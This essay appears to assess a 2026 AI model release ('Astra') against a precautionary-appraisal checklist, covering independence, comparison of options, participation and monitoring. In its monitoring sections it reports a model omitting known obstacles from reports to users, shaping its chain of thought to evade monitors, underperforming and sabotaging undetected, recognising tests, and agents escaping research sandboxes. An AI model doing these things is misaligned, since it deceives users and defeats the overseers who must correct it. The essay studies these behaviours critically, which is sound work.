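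Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared on 17 November. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. This resembles one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1. Unless OpenAI publishes the standard it applied, outsiders can't tell whether the new model met the existing standard or the company lowered it.

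### The seventeen-feature checklist

Stirling lists seventeen features of a precautionary appraisal, drawn from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons*, and illustrates each with a past case. He considers them mostly common sense and thinks a good risk assessment should have them too. The features fall into five groups.

| Group | Features | A case Stirling cites |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Freedom from institutional, disciplinary, economic and political interests | Vested interests held back attention to workers' illnesses from asbestos |
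| Breadth of uncertainties | More scenarios; a search for blind spots and dissent; proxies for harm; whole life cycles; indirect effects; industry trends and rule-breaking | PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, escaped when people scrapped old electrical equipment |
| Comparison of options | Open discussion of the burden of proof; alternatives; claimed benefits; an early start | Doctors overused diagnostic X-rays |
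| Participation | Knowledge from outside the specialist field; the values of everyone affected; citizens' checks on the framing | Officials did not let citizens check their assumptions about BSE |
| Monitoring and reversibility | Monitoring in preference to theoretical models; research on open questions; flexibility, diversity and resilience | Governments long neglected research that might have limited the BSE crisis |

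In the next table, "shown" means the public record describes most of a group's features in operation, and "partly shown" means it describes only some. "Absent" means OpenAI's four announcements between 7 August and 3 September cover the subject but describe none of the features. "Not determinable" means the company may have done the work in private.

| Group | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Partly shown | AISI and Apollo Research tested Astra, but OpenAI decided whether the safeguards were sufficient |
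| Breadth of uncertainties | Partly shown | OpenAI examined misuse, unauthorised action and danger during development, but said little about how risks from several developers add up |
| Comparison of options | Not determinable | OpenAI delayed and restricted Astra but published no comparison with other courses |
| Participation | Absent | The announcements describe work with agencies, safety organisations and testers, but no consultation of the affected public |
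| Monitoring and reversibility | Shown | OpenAI monitors all use of Astra with tools, can withdraw the model, and later paused work and shelved a successor |

Independence gets only a partial mark because the outsiders could advise OpenAI but not stop the release. The six-day investigation concerned the July incident, not Astra. OpenAI's contents list for the system card includes tests of Astra itself by AISI and Apollo, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, so the company had at least some of their findings at launch. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends the level and type of safeguards.

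Outside testing has its own dangers. OpenAI describes incidents during evaluations by AISI and by Irregular, a security company. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access to make its test realistic. Irregular meant to keep them offline, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. An independent evaluator therefore needs containment at least as good as the developer's.

OpenAI considered a fairly wide range of uncertainties, such as criminal use of Astra and the possibility that the model might act without permission, including during development. But the checklist also covers whole life cycles and indirect effects. If several developers' models can find software flaws quickly, the people who repair widely used software may receive more reports than they can handle, even if every model works as intended, and tests of Astra alone could not reveal this problem.

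Comparison is the hardest group to mark. OpenAI asked itself whether it had reduced the risk sufficiently, and a release could pass that test even if another course were better. The company could, for example, have given Astra to defenders some months before everyone else, or waited until it could monitor the model's reasoning more reliably. It may have considered both options.

Restrictions on cyber functions can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face had discovered in July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that Hugging Face's security team asked Anthropic's Claude models to analyse records of the attack. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own machines. Willison (2026) calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access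 to models harms software security. It is only one incident, and a vetting scheme might have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had joined before the attack.

The lack of participation is harder to excuse, because some of the affected people were easy to identify. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. OpenAI had committed on 7 August to working alongside civil society, but the August and September announcements do not describe anyone asking organisations like these beforehand how much risk they would accept.

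The release is strongest on reversibility, because OpenAI runs Astra on its own servers and can cut off a user or withdraw the model. But it can't recall an attack tool that someone has already made with Astra. Until OpenAI cuts off access, monitoring is the only defence against this misuse, and it has also drawn the most serious criticism.

### Was it proportionate?

OpenAI can make a good case that its precautions were proportionate. It acted because it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof, and accepted delays and substantial costs. It restricted the most dangerous functions but let most users have the rest of the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its safeguards might interrupt legitimate customers' long tasks or work unrelated to cybersecurity.

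The protections had also improved. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol 59 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 51 per cent chance of at least one success in eight tries against Astra, compared with about 65 per cent in two tries against Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's separate filters. But a patient attacker can easily make eight tries, so OpenAI still needed the filters and the restrictions on access.

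Critics worry most about monitoring. Before answering, a model like Astra writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought, which other programs check for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control this text better than Sol can and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

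OpenAI replies that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Forkast notes that monitors which looked only at Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol. Forkast also reports that in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort, Apollo found signs that Astra had detected that it was being tested. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, warned that future designs that put less of their reasoning into text could destroy this kind of monitoring.

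*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that OpenAI's evidence does not justify several of its claims, and that some apparent improvements in behaviour may be warning signs. A clean test result is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model often recognises tests. A halving in the number of flags could mean that the model misbehaves less or that it has become better at avoiding flags.

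These criticisms weaken the case for Astra's alignment more than the case for restricting its cyber functions. OpenAI's restrictions on outsiders were proportionate to a danger it had measured fairly well, though a longer head start for defenders might have been better. Its confidence that Astra would not act without permission rested on weaker evidence, and the AISI result shows that this evidence did not cover every important setting. OpenAI partly compensated by monitoring every use of Astra with tools, but by then its monitors could learn less from the model's reasoning.

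The critics' objection that OpenAI judged its own model holds regardless of the quality of the tests. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the evaluations and decided what "sufficiently" meant, while competing for customers. It shelved GPT-6.1, which shows that a company in this position can still decide against a release. But outsiders cannot tell how often commercial pressure changed its decisions, because OpenAI did not have to defend its reasoning to anyone who could reject it.

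### What an outside regulator would change

The mark for independence would rise to "shown" if a regulator had the power to refuse a release, had its own specialists and did not depend on the developer for money. AISI already had the specialists and had access to Astra before release, so the main thing it lacked was the power to refuse the release.

If the regulator made developers publish the alternatives they had considered and their reasons for rejecting them, but let them keep the details of attacks confidential, the mark for comparison would no longer be "not determinable". It might fall to "absent", but that would be useful to know. Breadth would probably improve too, because a regulator that saw several companies' models and incident reports could study their combined effects.

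Participation would improve only if the law required it. The American committee on pathogen research kept its approvals and reasons secret even though it was a public body. The mark for monitoring would not change much either, though a regulator could set a deadline for stopping a run after an alert and penalise a company that missed it.

A regulator would have had drawbacks too. It would have relied on many of the same imperfect tests as OpenAI, and it might well have needed more than 27 days. During that time defenders would have lacked Astra, while attackers could have used whatever models other developers had released. The regulator would also not have helped in July unless its powers covered tests inside the company, where the agents broke out.

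### Gaps that no procedure could have closed

Better procedure could have closed several of the gaps in this case without any new science. OpenAI could have followed up the warning signs in its training runs, extended its monitoring before July and published the standard that GPT-6.1 failed.

Other gaps would have remained under any procedure available in September 2026. Nobody could have shown that Astra would behave the same way in real use as it had in tests, because researchers had no reliable way to hide a test from a model that checks for one. AISI's simulations could show that Astra would sometimes attack, but not how often it would do so across millions of real tasks with all safeguards on. No panel or regulator could have estimated with any confidence how many criminals would try to use it.

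No one could have listed every way out of OpenAI's research systems. The company spent weeks hardening them after the July incident, but a model still got out in September through a mistake in the set-up. The company's agents then found weaknesses in almost every remaining connection, which suggests there were more to find. Cutting off the internet during training was a better response than further repairs alone, because it doesn't depend on finding every flaw. But the same measure can't protect the public from a released model, since customers pay for Astra partly because it can work online.
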